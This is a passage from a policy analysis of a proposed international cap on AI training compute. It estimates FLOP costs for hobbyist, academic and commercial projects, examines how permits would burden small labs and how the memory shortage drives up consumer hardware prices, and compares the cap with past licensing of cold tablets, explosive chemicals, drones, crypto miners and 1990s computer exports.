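| 8 RTX 3090 | 177 | 1,250 |
| 8 A100 | 35 | 77 |
| 8 H100 | 15 | 32 |

These times support MIRI's claim that hobbyists will not cross the threshold by accident. But a laboratory with a single eight-H100 server could cross it in a month of ordinary work.

Fine-tuning takes far less. Suppose a hobbyist adapts an 8-billion-parameter model with 50,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times. That is 75 million tokens, so

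6 × 8 billion × 75 million = 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

An RTX 5090 could do this fine-tuning in about 12 hours if the hobbyist saved memory by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of new ones. The total compute is about 1/28,000 of the 10²³ limit.

Companies that adapt large models to a new language or profession could come much closer to the limits. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, which would need approval. Training it on about 240 billion tokens or more would fall under the ban.

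### Recent projects on each side

In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released nanochat, a program that trains a simple chatbot in about four hours on eight rented H100s, for roughly $100. Each run uses about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a hobbyist could do about 250 runs before the total reached 10²² FLOP.

Much academic work is equally small. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) used an Apple M4 Pro for some of its training, and its follow-up experiments of August 2026 took about 45 hours on one H100. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), on models of brain scans, used about 10,347 GPU-hours, mostly on Nvidia A800s. At 40 percent of the chips' top speed, that is about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the whole project.

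*Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) describes a harder case, a set of models that learn the microscopic structure of the human brain. Training them took 9.4 × 10²² FLOP on JUPITER, a German supercomputer. That total covers models of three sizes, and every run could have stayed below 10²² FLOP only if there were at least ten runs. Even then, inspectors might count the runs together, because the MIRI agreement's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which researchers train many versions to find the best settings. The European Commission, by contrast, lets developers leave out experiments whose results they discard.

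The table adds three other projects from 2025. Their totals come from the 6 × P × D formula and the amounts of data the developers reported.

| Project | Developer | Training FLOP | Under the MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat | One programmer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | No approval needed |
| Brain-scan models | Research group | 5 × 10²¹ in total | No approval needed |
| Brain-structure models | Research group | 9.4 × 10²² in total | Approval needed unless every run was below 10²² and counted separately |
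| AFM-4.5B, a language model | Arcee AI, a start-up | 2.2 × 10²³ | Approval needed |
| Apertus 8B, a language model | Swiss universities | 7.2 × 10²³ | Approval needed |
| Evo 2 40B, a model of DNA | Arc Institute, a non-profit | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption |
| Apertus 70B, a language model | Swiss universities | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption |

Swiss universities could train Apertus because they share a national supercomputer with more than 10,000 AI chips. Few other academics have anything comparable.

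### What academics have

The newest figures come from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to extract hardware details from 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing and checked its accuracy against 400 papers that people had read. Among papers with usable details, the median reported computing power rose from 91 TFLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 TFLOP/s in 2025, or about 1.3 H100s. Only 11.7 percent of the papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. Running at 40 percent of its top speed, the median 2025 hardware would need almost eight months to reach 10²² FLOP.

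Published papers may understate how many GPUs researchers use. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. For 140 of those papers, they could compare the published number of GPUs with the author's answer, and in 46 percent the author had used more. But their wider review of papers from 2022 to 2024 found a median of only four GPUs. Studies of pre-training used significantly more than studies of fine-tuning or running models.

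Khandelwal and colleagues also asked academics what they could not do. In April 2024, 50 people at 35 institutions responded, about 60 percent of them PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for several days at a time. Some waited two or three days for a turn, and 41 percent had no way to run a job across several machines. Seventeen percent reported pre-training models with fewer than a billion parameters. Eighty-five percent had no budget for renting cloud computers. The survey was small, and recruiting through social media and personal contacts may have attracted people with complaints. Allen and Taufer still relied on it in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026).

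Most academics therefore lack the hardware to reach the approval threshold, regardless of the law. A cap would first affect the heaviest users of computing power, who were also the most worried about getting enough of it in an older survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Papers that use more computing power do not seem to be much more influential. Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times the computing power ranked only about 3.5 percentage points higher in citations, after adjusting for topic and other differences. The best-equipped fifth of papers had more than 80 percent of the reported computing power but less than a third of the citations. This suggests that plenty of useful research can be done with less than 10²² FLOP, although citations don't show which experiments researchers gave up for lack of chips.

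### Asking for permission

A university group training a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens would use 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would review the group's code and data before the run, on site or through a secure system, and a log would record which data they opened. They could refuse the run if the group did not give them enough access, which could be a problem for a hospital or company with confidential records.

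Either the American or the Chinese inspectors could then refuse approval or demand changes, and Article IV sets no deadline for their decision. Once training began, the group could make small changes from a pre-approved list and would have to report each one. Researchers often adjust a run when something goes wrong, so the group would have to predict likely problems in advance. The inspectorate could ask for copies of the model at any stage and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

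The group would also be limited to methods on an approved list. This would matter little to a biologist who wants a standard model for a new kind of data. It would effectively ban a computer scientist from testing a new training method above 10²² FLOP, and the agreement's separate restrictions on AI research might apply below that level too. In the review by Hao and colleagues, 47 percent of papers were mainly about new algorithms. Many of those would probably count as harmless under the agreement, but the researchers would need to check whether theirs did.

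### Could only large firms afford the paperwork?

The cost of an application would depend more on the number of documents and visits than on the size of the model. MIRI says a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around $1 million, so one of 10²² FLOP should cost about $10,000. An application that took $20,000 of staff time to prepare would triple the cost of the smaller run and add 2 percent to the cost of the larger one.

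From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* makes a similar argument about licensing in general. It favours limits on total FLOP because they treat all companies alike, whereas licences tend to help established firms and harm start-ups. The MIRI agreement has both a limit and licensing. Its ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would affect the largest developers most, since they train such models. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a large firm could employ specialists to handle licence applications, while a start-up's engineers would have to do this work themselves.

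Allen and Taufer describe how universities with administrative staff can prepare more grant applications, and the grants they win pay for more staff. Researchers without that support do the paperwork in time they would otherwise spend on research. The evidence concerns grants rather than training permits, but a permit system without help for small applicants would probably have the same effect.

European law is much less restrictive than the MIRI agreement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers' duties usually begin at 10²³ FLOP, ten times the agreement's approval threshold. The Commission first suggested 10²² but raised the figure after a public consultation. Developers who release a model in the EU must keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They do not need permission to train, and those who release the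 model free under an open licence are exempt from most of the documentation.

The EU is also more lenient about fine-tuning. A company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot estimate the original compute for one of the most powerful models, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. That is 33 times the level at which the MIRI agreement would ban fine-tuning.

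The EU can be lenient because its rules are not meant to stop anyone from building more capable AI. An agreement that is meant to do so has to check runs before they start, but it could still reduce the burden on small laboratories. Below 10²⁴ FLOP, the inspectorate could presume approval for the kinds of work that it may exempt from the ban, such as medical technology. National computing centres could also prepare applications for the groups that use their machines. In the United States, the pilot of one national computing programme supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. But researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up 71 percent of the users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, so this help might still not reach small colleges.

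The number of applications should be manageable, at least near the top of the range. In July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* reported that Epoch AI had found at least 201 models trained with 10²³ FLOP or more, and possibly another 126. Nobody has a similar count of runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, where most university applications would fall.

### What home users would lose

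Few home users train anything near 10²² FLOP, so supporters of a cap can fairly say it would hardly restrict training at home. Many home users' complaint is about the models they download, which they run because they don't want a company to read their conversations or decide which questions a model may answer. Some also argue that open models put pressure on the big companies, since a dissatisfied customer can switch to a free model that is only a few months behind. If no new open models appeared, that alternative would fall further behind the paid services every year.

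Astral Codex Ten counts Plan A's ban on new open-weight models as a real drawback, but suggests that companies might have stopped releasing them by 2030 anyway. The latest open models already cost more than $100 million to train, and Scott Alexander asks whether companies would keep giving them away if the price rose to $10 billion. Plan A would also make companies publish their research, so that any firm with enough computing power could build a comparable model. That might preserve competition between companies, but it would not help someone with one graphics card, who can run a finished model but lacks the computing power to train one from published research.

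Academics depend on other people's models almost as much. Only 13 percent of the papers that Hao and colleagues reviewed were about pre-training. Most of the others were about running or adapting existing models, most commonly Meta's open Llama models. Losing new open models would therefore affect far more people than would ever apply to train one. At first they could keep using the models they already had, but ten years into a halt, students might still be fine-tuning the same ones.

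## Shared factories, memory supply and prices

A limit on AI chip production could change the price of a gaming card or a phone even if the law covered neither. A few companies make the most important parts for all these products, and AI companies have been outbidding other buyers for those parts.

### What AI chips share with consumer devices

Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that they cut into individual chips. TSMC processes the wafers for most leading AI chips, as well as those for Nvidia's gaming cards, the PlayStation 5 and Apple's phones. Manufacturing processes have names in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process. Products compete most directly for factory capacity when they need the same process.

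Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. They sell it in several forms, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI chips and GDDR for graphics cards. A finished HBM chip is no use in a phone, but a factory that devotes more wafers to HBM has fewer left for other types of DRAM.

| Product | Processor wafers | Main memory | CoWoS packaging |
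|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI chips | TSMC, 5 nm family or 3 nm | HBM | Yes |
| RTX 50 gaming cards | TSMC, 5 nm family | GDDR7 or GDDR6 | No |
| PlayStation 5 | TSMC, 7 or 6 nm | GDDR6 | No |
| New high-end phones | Mostly TSMC, 3 nm or newer | Low-power DRAM | No |

CoWoS is TSMC's method of joining a processor and its HBM on one base. It was the main bottleneck for AI chips in 2023, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. TSMC has since added a lot of packaging capacity, so wafers and memory, which consumer products also need, are now scarcer than packaging.

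Making HBM leaves less memory for other buyers than making the same amount of ordinary DRAM, because each gigabyte takes three to four times as much wafer area. The 80 GB on one H100 uses enough wafer area to supply 15 to 20 PCs with 16 GB of ordinary DRAM each.

Phones used to take far more of TSMC's advanced wafers than AI chips did, and AI companies grew by outbidding phone makers. That became harder as use of TSMC's 3 nm lines rose from about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 to roughly 100 percent by the end of the year. According to CNAS, TSMC also reserves some capacity for dependable customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. Gamers have less protection, since Nvidia can use its own share of the wafers for AI chips instead of gaming cards.

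### What Article VI would control

Under Article VI of the MIRI agreement, inspectors would start at the factories that make processors and HBM, and follow AI chips through testing, packaging and assembly. If inspectors could not track a factory's AI chips, the factory would have to stop making them until the inspectorate accepted its safeguards, but it could keep making phone chips.

The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips factories make in total each year. The draft gives no number, but says the limit should allow owners to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. Based on the estimates given earlier, companies will have sold 30 to 46 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing total sales to 50 to 66 million. If chips last five years, replacing them would take 10 to 13 million a year, about 70 percent less than 2026 sales.

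The trade rules depend on the product and the buyer:

| Product | Sales among members | Sales to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Tracked, normally approved | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the whole Executive Council agrees | Normally refused |
| Other chips made at 28 nm or better | Free | Only with authorisation and tracking |
| Equipment for making those other chips | Free | Only with authorisation and tracking |

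Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to have little effect on other products. This is plausible for phone chips, which are easy to recognise, but less so for chip-making equipment. The draft agreement's definition of equipment covers any machine used to make, test or package AI chips, including lithography machines, and TSMC uses the same machines for phone processors. A company expanding a factory that made both kinds of chip might need approval from the United States and China, even if it wanted the extra capacity for phones. The drafters are stricter about equipment because a country that left the agreement could use it to make chips for many years.

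If monitoring proved impossible, the drafters would consider banning all new AI chips, possibly including graphics cards.

### A gamer in a country outside the agreement

If gaming cards counted as AI chips, members would normally refuse to sell them to a country that had not joined. Even if the cards did not count, sellers would need authorisation, because the cards use processes far more advanced than 28 nm. The same requirement would cover all of Nvidia's main gaming cards since 2012 and every PlayStation since the PlayStation 4. The draft does not say how readily inspectors should approve such sales, or whether selling a finished console counts as selling the chips inside it. It also makes no exception for posting a used card to a friend abroad.

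The trade rules would not take away cards that people in countries outside the agreement already owned, though replacements would probably become expensive. Gamers in those countries could also stream games from servers in member countries, since Article VI does not block remote access. Scher and colleagues mention blocking it as a possible further step. They see access to chips as a reason for countries to join, and expect nearly all to do so.

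### The memory shortage

The shortage began in the second half of 2025. The market research firm TrendForce reported in *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) that DRAM makers' revenue rose 30.9 percent in the third quarter, to $41.4 billion, and that their inventories were almost gone. TrendForce then forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 45 to 50 percent in the fourth quarter (TelecomLead, *Global DRAM Market Poised for Strong Price Surge in Late 2025*). For the first quarter of 2026, it forecast a further rise of 90 to 95 percent (I-Connect007, *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*). Together, the two increases would nearly triple the price in six months.

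TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* gives the contract price of a common 2 GB chip of PC memory as $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. At those prices, the cost of the chips for 32 GB rose from $139 to $768. DRAM makers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while the amount of memory they shipped rose by about 4 percent.

HBM accounts for only part of this. Its share of DRAM revenue fell in that quarter because sales of ordinary memory grew even faster. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, rely heavily on ordinary servers that use the same kind of memory as PCs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's DRAM was in personal computers, and later said people had taken the remark out of context.

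Memory now takes up 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending, according to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), which forecasts 68 percent for 2027. TrendForce also expects the companies' total capital spending to rise by half, so their spending on memory would more than double and their spending on everything else would fall by about 9 percent.

Prices are now rising more slowly, but few people in the industry expect them to fall. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to a rise in DRAM prices of 8 to 31 percent over 2027. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50 percent less DRAM for two to three quarters. Micron's chief executive doesn't expect the shortage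 to ease until 2028, according to GamesRadar+'s *As Steam Machine and Xbox are latest to fall to the RAMpocalpyse*.

### Graphics cards, consoles and PCs

Graphics cards became 35 percent more expensive in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries. The RTX 5050, Nvidia's cheapest current gaming card, had an unusually steep rise in the United States, from $310 in September to $420 in October. It cost 68 percent more than its official price there, and 41 percent more across all ten countries.

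Graphics memory is scarce for the same reasons as other DRAM. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that AI chips now drive most of the growth in demand for GDDR7, while manufacturers prioritize server memory and are phasing out the older GDDR6.

Memory explains a much larger share of the price increase for a cheap card than for an expensive one. TechRadar puts the average price of DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit, up from 20 to 30 cents before the shortage. That adds a little over $100 to the cost of the RTX 5050's 8 GB, about 60 percent of the card's $171 rise above its official price. It adds $410 to $435 for the RTX 5090's 32 GB, only about a seventh of that card's rise from $1,999 to $5,090. Graphics memory may cost more than average, but even at twice these prices it would explain less than a third of the RTX 5090's increase. The rest is presumably due to Nvidia's limited supply of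 these cards and high demand for them, including for AI.

Supply may shrink further. In late November, *Nvidia might be about to cut GPU supply in a major way* (Allan, 2026) reported a rumour that Nvidia would supply 20 to 30 percent fewer gaming cards over the following months. According to *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%* (Faisal, 2026), the rumour came from a Chinese distributors' forum and Nvidia had not confirmed it. Faisal also reported that Colorful, which makes cards with Nvidia's chips, had raised its wholesale price for the RTX 5080 in China by about $420.

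Consoles usually get cheaper with age, but the PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X have become more expensive. PlayStation announced a US price of $649.99 for the PlayStation 5 from 2 April 2026, which is $150 more than at its launch in 2020. An Xbox Series X with a disc drive has cost $799.99 since August, $300 more than at launch, according to VGC's *Microsoft is raising the price of Xbox consoles by $100-$150*. Xbox (2026) blamed the prices of memory and storage, which had risen more than 2.5-fold and which it expected to double again by autumn 2027.

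Sony, which makes the PlayStation, blamed only "the global economic landscape". Analysts quoted in TechRadar's *'Every price rise this generation has been a test'* also point to tariffs, inflation and a weak yen. But memory now makes up 23 to 42 percent of the cost of a console's components, up from about 15 percent. Console makers agree memory prices months in advance, so the latest increases may not have reached shop prices yet.

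Buyers have responded by buying less. In May 2026, CNAS cited forecasts that the PC market would shrink by 11 percent over the year and the smartphone market by 13 percent. By the third quarter, shipments of both were down about 20 percent, according to TechRadar. Sony shipped 2.6 million PlayStation 5s in its latest quarter, down from 4 million a year earlier.

### Could a cap make consumer hardware cheaper?

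If AI demand raised these prices, cutting AI chip production should lower them. A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect:

new price ÷ old price = (new supply ÷ old supply)^(−1/ε)

Here ε is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If AI buyers take 55 percent of a fixed supply of memory and consumers take 45 percent, a cap that cut AI purchases by a fifth would leave consumers with 56 percent.

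| ε | Fall in memory price |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.13 | 81% |

The value of 0.13 is a crude estimate from the shortage, when device shipments fell by about 20 percent and PC memory became 5.5 times as expensive. It ignores any reduction in the amount of memory in each device, so the true value is probably higher. The prices of finished products would fall much less than memory prices. A 35 percent drop in memory prices would cut a console's component costs by roughly 8 to 15 percent.

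There is strong evidence that AI demand raised consumer prices, but the claim that a cap would lower them is only an inference. Article VI limits AI chips but not ordinary servers, so data centres running existing models could keep buying the memory that PCs need. Manufacturers might also cut output to protect their profits. If gaming cards counted as AI chips, the yearly limit would cover them too, and their prices could rise.

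Restricting only some AI chips would not be enough to help gamers. When sales of Nvidia's H200 to China stalled in March 2026, the company moved the TSMC capacity to its newer Vera Rubin AI chips, according to CNAS, so gamers did not benefit. Plan A might not help them either. Its limit would let chip production grow faster than it has recently, and the permits or taxes it might impose on consumer chips would raise prices directly.

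### Could it slow the improvement of consumer chips?

AI revenue also pays for factories and research, so a cap could eventually leave consumers with fewer or slower chips. The evidence that revenue affects factory building is fairly good. Memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and CNAS names those cuts as one cause of the shortage. Now that they are very profitable, they are building again. Micron spent $7.8 billion in one quarter, partly on new DRAM, storage and HBM capacity (S&P Global, 2026).

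Micron could probably keep investing if prices fell moderately. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 84.9 percent, and would still be about 70 percent if its prices halved and its costs stayed the same. It also spent less than a third of the cash from its operations on new capacity and equipment.

The claim that AI revenue makes consumer chips improve faster is mostly conjecture. Phone sales helped pay for new manufacturing processes long before the AI boom. Nvidia's 2022 and 2025 gaming cards use the same TSMC process, even though the company's AI income grew enormously in between. A cap might leave Nvidia with less money for chip design, or it might give the company a reason to assign more engineers to gaming cards and make them on newer processes.

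Consumers would probably notice lower prices first, because manufacturers could start moving wafers from AI chips to other products within months. A new factory takes two to four years to build, so the effects of cancelling one would appear much later.

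## What licensing of other dual-use goods shows

Governments already restrict many ordinary goods that a few buyers might misuse, from cold tablets to drones. Some rules limit how much a person may buy, some require a licence or registration, and some allow private buyers only a weaker version. No country has tried any of these on gaming cards as part of a compute cap, so the results of restricting other goods are the best available evidence of how such rules would work.

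### Cold tablets and methamphetamine

Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose but is also used to make the illegal stimulant methamphetamine. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which became law in March 2006, limits how Americans can buy it. According to FDA's *Legal Requirements for the Sale and Purchase of Drug Products Containing Pseudoephedrine*, shops must keep the tablets behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, and buyers must show photo identification and sign a logbook, which the shop keeps for at least two years. Pharmacist's Letter's *An addition to the renewed Patriot Act will restrict sales* gives the limits as 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, or about 300 standard tablets a month. An adult taking the maximum dose every day would need about 240, so the monthly limit is enough for nearly any patient.

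Thirty-five states had introduced similar rules at different times from 2004 onwards, so their effect could be measured. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimated that the rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 percent. Small laboratories closed most often, so production within the United States fell by less, about 25 percent. The study found no sign that the drug became more expensive or that fewer people used it. Users had apparently switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, including Mexico.

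The number of laboratories did not stay down either. Police found 24,155 laboratories and dump sites in 2004, 6,951 in 2007 and 15,314 in 2010, according to Safety News Alert's *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?* GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US Congress's audit office, attributes the increase to a new method for making small batches and to "smurfing", in which an organiser recruits people who each buy the legal amount at several shops. Some states linked the shops' logbooks electronically, which stopped individuals from exceeding the limit but did not reduce the number of laboratories, because each recruit could stay within it.

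Smurfing, or splitting a purchase among many buyers to get around a limit, would be cheap with graphics cards. Suppose a government allowed each person one RTX 5090 a year. Someone who wanted 38, enough to exceed the MIRI agreement's limit as measured by TPP, could recruit 38 buyers and pay them $100 each. That would add $3,800, or 2 percent, to a bill of about $193,000. During the 2021 shortage, many shops allowed one card per customer, and resellers got around the limit with automated orders and multiple addresses.

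The tablet rules inconvenienced people with colds. Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham (2015), in *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, had about 2,000 people choose between imaginary cold medicines with different prices and restrictions. On average, people wanted $9.68 off a box to accept buying it from behind the counter, and $14.17 off to accept needing a prescription. Having to show identification made no significant difference. At an estimated 57 million boxes a year, the counter rule alone would cost legitimate buyers the equivalent of about $550 million annually. The true cost could be lower, because people may exaggerate such dislikes when no money is involved.

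An inconvenience worth $10 matters a lot to someone buying a box of tablets, but it is only 0.2 percent of the price of an RTX 5090. Gamers would have more reason to worry about being refused and about the government keeping a record of what they own.

Many manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine, which shops could sell without restrictions. Americans spent $1.76 billion on 242 million packages of oral phenylephrine products in 2022, according to FDA figures quoted by CSPI (2025), a consumer group. In 2023 the FDA's advisers voted 16–0 that oral phenylephrine does not work at the standard dose, and the FDA's *Proposed Administrative Order OTC000036* would remove it from the list of approved decongestants. Gamers would have better substitutes, since nearly every game that runs on an RTX 5090 also runs on a slower card.

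### Controlling suppliers instead of shoppers

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 attempts to restrict the ingredients of illegal drugs. By their count, 14 worked:

| Target | Attempts | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| A single company supplying drug makers | 2 | 2 |

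Even some of the successful retail rules closed only small laboratories and didn't affect the price of the drug, because large producers don't buy their ingredients at pharmacies.

Action against suppliers had much larger effects. In 1995 the US government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine ingredients. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent, and hospital admissions linked to amphetamines halved. But the price recovered within four months, and most of the other effects had nearly disappeared after 18 months.

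Methamphetamine producers recover quickly because they can change their ingredients and move their laboratories. The DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025) attributes most of the American supply to Mexico. More than 98 percent of the samples its chemists analysed were made from a different ingredient, and average purity was about 95 percent. *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* (Blemings and Cunningham, 2024) concludes that the controls were probably worthwhile at first but weakened in the long run because producers adapted. Controls on ingredients for cocaine and heroin, which are harder to replace, seem to have stayed effective longer, though few studies cover them.

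This is a good argument for enforcing a compute cap by watching factories and wholesalers before shops. Drug makers found new ingredients within months or years, while a country without access to TSMC's factories would need much longer to build its own. People who wanted to train a prohibited model could more easily adapt by renting computers abroad or using better algorithms, and rules on the sale of graphics cards would not prevent either.

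### Licences to buy chemicals

The European Union restricts chemicals that people can use to make explosives, many of which also have household uses. Under rules that took effect in September 2014, each country could ban private purchases of the most dangerous ones, require a licence, or let people buy them if the shop registered the sale.

Registration was the least effective approach. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) reports that terrorists, especially those planning to die in an attack, did not mind identifying themselves in shops. In many cases investigators found afterwards that the attackers had registered purchases under their real names. The police could not act on the lists unless somebody passed them on in time.

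Other parts of the system worked better. Some shops stopped selling the restricted products, and several governments reported fewer police cases involving them. In 2015 staff at a German shop reported a suspicious purchase and helped the police prevent an attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt. But many retailers did not know they were selling restricted chemicals. Even people with licences had trouble finding shops that still stocked the chemicals, and some hobbyists had to pay more for alternatives.

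The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) ended the registration option. Since February 2021, private individuals may not buy, own or use the restricted chemicals above set concentrations, unless their country issues licences and they have one. For hydrogen peroxide, a common disinfectant and bleach, the limit is 12 percent, or 35 percent with a licence. Officials must consider whether the applicant has a real need, whether a weaker product would do, and whether the applicant has a criminal record. Private buyers can no longer get four of the chemicals above the limit even with a licence, because legislators saw no legitimate private use for them. Professionals can still buy them after declaring what they are for.

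Attacks are rare, so it is hard to measure how much the new rules have helped. They show two problems with licensing graphics cards. First, an official could easily accept that a freelance animator needs an RTX 5090, but would have no way of knowing whether the animator also trains models at night. Second, a concentration limit works because a weak solution is much less useful to a bomb maker, whereas slow graphics cards remain useful to someone who can afford more of them.

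A sales register might work better for chips than for chemicals in one respect, which is that officials would have more time to act on it. An attacker can use a chemical soon after buying it, perhaps before anyone checks the register. Sixteen H100s would need two years to complete a training run that the MIRI agreement prohibits, so officials would have time to notice that one buyer had accumulated too many chips.

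### Registering drones

Drones resemble graphics cards more than tablets or chemicals do, because they last for years and often change hands. In December 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring owners to register drones that weigh more than 250 grams. Hobbyists pay $5 for three years, and one registration covers all their drones. A court struck down the rule for hobbyists in May 2017, because Congress had forbidden new rules for model aircraft, but Congress restored it that December. The FAA had more than a million registrations by January 2018.

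The drone register is cheap and many people comply, but it is hard to show that it has made flying safer. The FAA still receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports. A register helps only if somebody can connect a drone in the air with its owner, so the United States also requires most registered drones to broadcast their identity and position, and has fully enforced this since March 2024. The equivalent for graphics cards would be software that reported what each card was doing, which would intrude on owners far more than a register does.

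Manufacturers also designed products to avoid the rule. In 2019 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, released a 249-gram model, much as Nvidia built the RTX 4090 D to fall just below an export limit. The drone's light weight did make it less dangerous in a collision.

### Registering crypto miners

Kazakhstan and Russia began registering cryptocurrency miners to protect their electricity supply and collect taxes. When China banned mining in 2021, many miners moved to Kazakhstan, where power was cheap, and helped cause shortages. The government estimated that unregistered miners were using up to 1,200 megawatts, twice as much as registered ones. In early 2022, 106 mining sites shut down, about half of them voluntarily. Since April 2023 Kazakhstan has required miners to have a licence and register their machines.

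Since November 2024, Russia has required companies and sole traders that mine cryptocurrency to register. Other individuals may mine without registering if they use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month. By mid-2025 only about 30 percent of miners had registered, according to the finance ministry.

The Russian limit of 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month allows an average power draw of about 8.2 kilowatts. Eight RTX 5090s draw 4.6 kilowatts at full power, so a home rig would be exempt. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts and would exceed the limit if they ran all the time. Electricity use, which power companies already measure, could therefore separate home computers from clusters of the size that the MIRI agreement covers. But it could only be a reason for further checks, because it would also flag people who heat a large house or charge several cars.

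The low Russian figure suggests that compliance with a register of graphics cards could also be poor. Miners are easier to find than most owners of graphics cards because they use power day and night, yet many stayed off the register, which would have exposed them to taxes and regional bans on mining. Card owners would have a similar reason to avoid registering if they expected it to lead to confiscation.

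### Weaker versions for private buyers

Civilian GPS receivers have long had limits meant to keep them out of missiles. The traditional rule, from Cold War export controls, required a receiver to stop working when it was both above 18 kilometres and moving faster than 1,000 knots (about 1,850 kilometres an hour). This doesn't affect drivers or hikers, but it sometimes affects amateur balloonists, because some manufacturers made their receivers stop above 18 kilometres at any speed. Balloonists can buy other models, and engineers can avoid the limits altogether by calculating positions with open-source software and a general-purpose radio.

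Buyers are more likely to notice the limit on thermal cameras. US export rules are much looser for cameras that show no more than nine frames a second, so American companies sell many of their cheaper models at that speed. That is fast enough to find a leak in a roof, but moving people and animals look jerky. Chinese companies now sell small thermal cameras that show 25 frames a second for a few hundred dollars, so the American limit no longer keeps faster cameras off the world market.

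Buyers have also removed restrictions that manufacturers imposed for commercial reasons. In 2013 hobbyists discovered that a cheap camera from the American company FLIR had the same sensor as a much more expensive one. They changed the cheaper camera's software settings and increased its resolution from 80 × 60 to 320 × 240 pixels. Nvidia's mining limiter failed in a similar way, and people would probably try even harder to remove a limit in a graphics card's software.

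The speed limit on GPS receivers hardly affects ordinary users because missiles fly far faster than cars drive. Games and AI training use the same arithmetic at the same speed, so there is no comparable gap in which to set a limit for graphics cards.

### The Power Mac G4 and the PlayStation 2

Export controls have affected home computers before. In the 1990s the United States measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of TPP. Exporters needed a licence or had to give advance notice before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any of about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

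Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer released in August 1999, exceeded that limit. Apple advertised it on television surrounded by tanks and boasted that the US government had classified it as a weapon. President Clinton had announced a higher limit in July, but Congress had six months to review it, so the restriction lasted until January 2000.

The government then kept raising the limit:

| Announced | Limit, MTOPS |
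|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 95-fold in just over six years, changing five times in the last two and a half years. On average it doubled about every 11 months. Ordinary computers were improving quickly, and officials did not want to require paperwork for machines that anyone could buy in a shop. By 2001 the Clinton administration also acknowledged that foreign buyers could get around the limit by connecting smaller computers.

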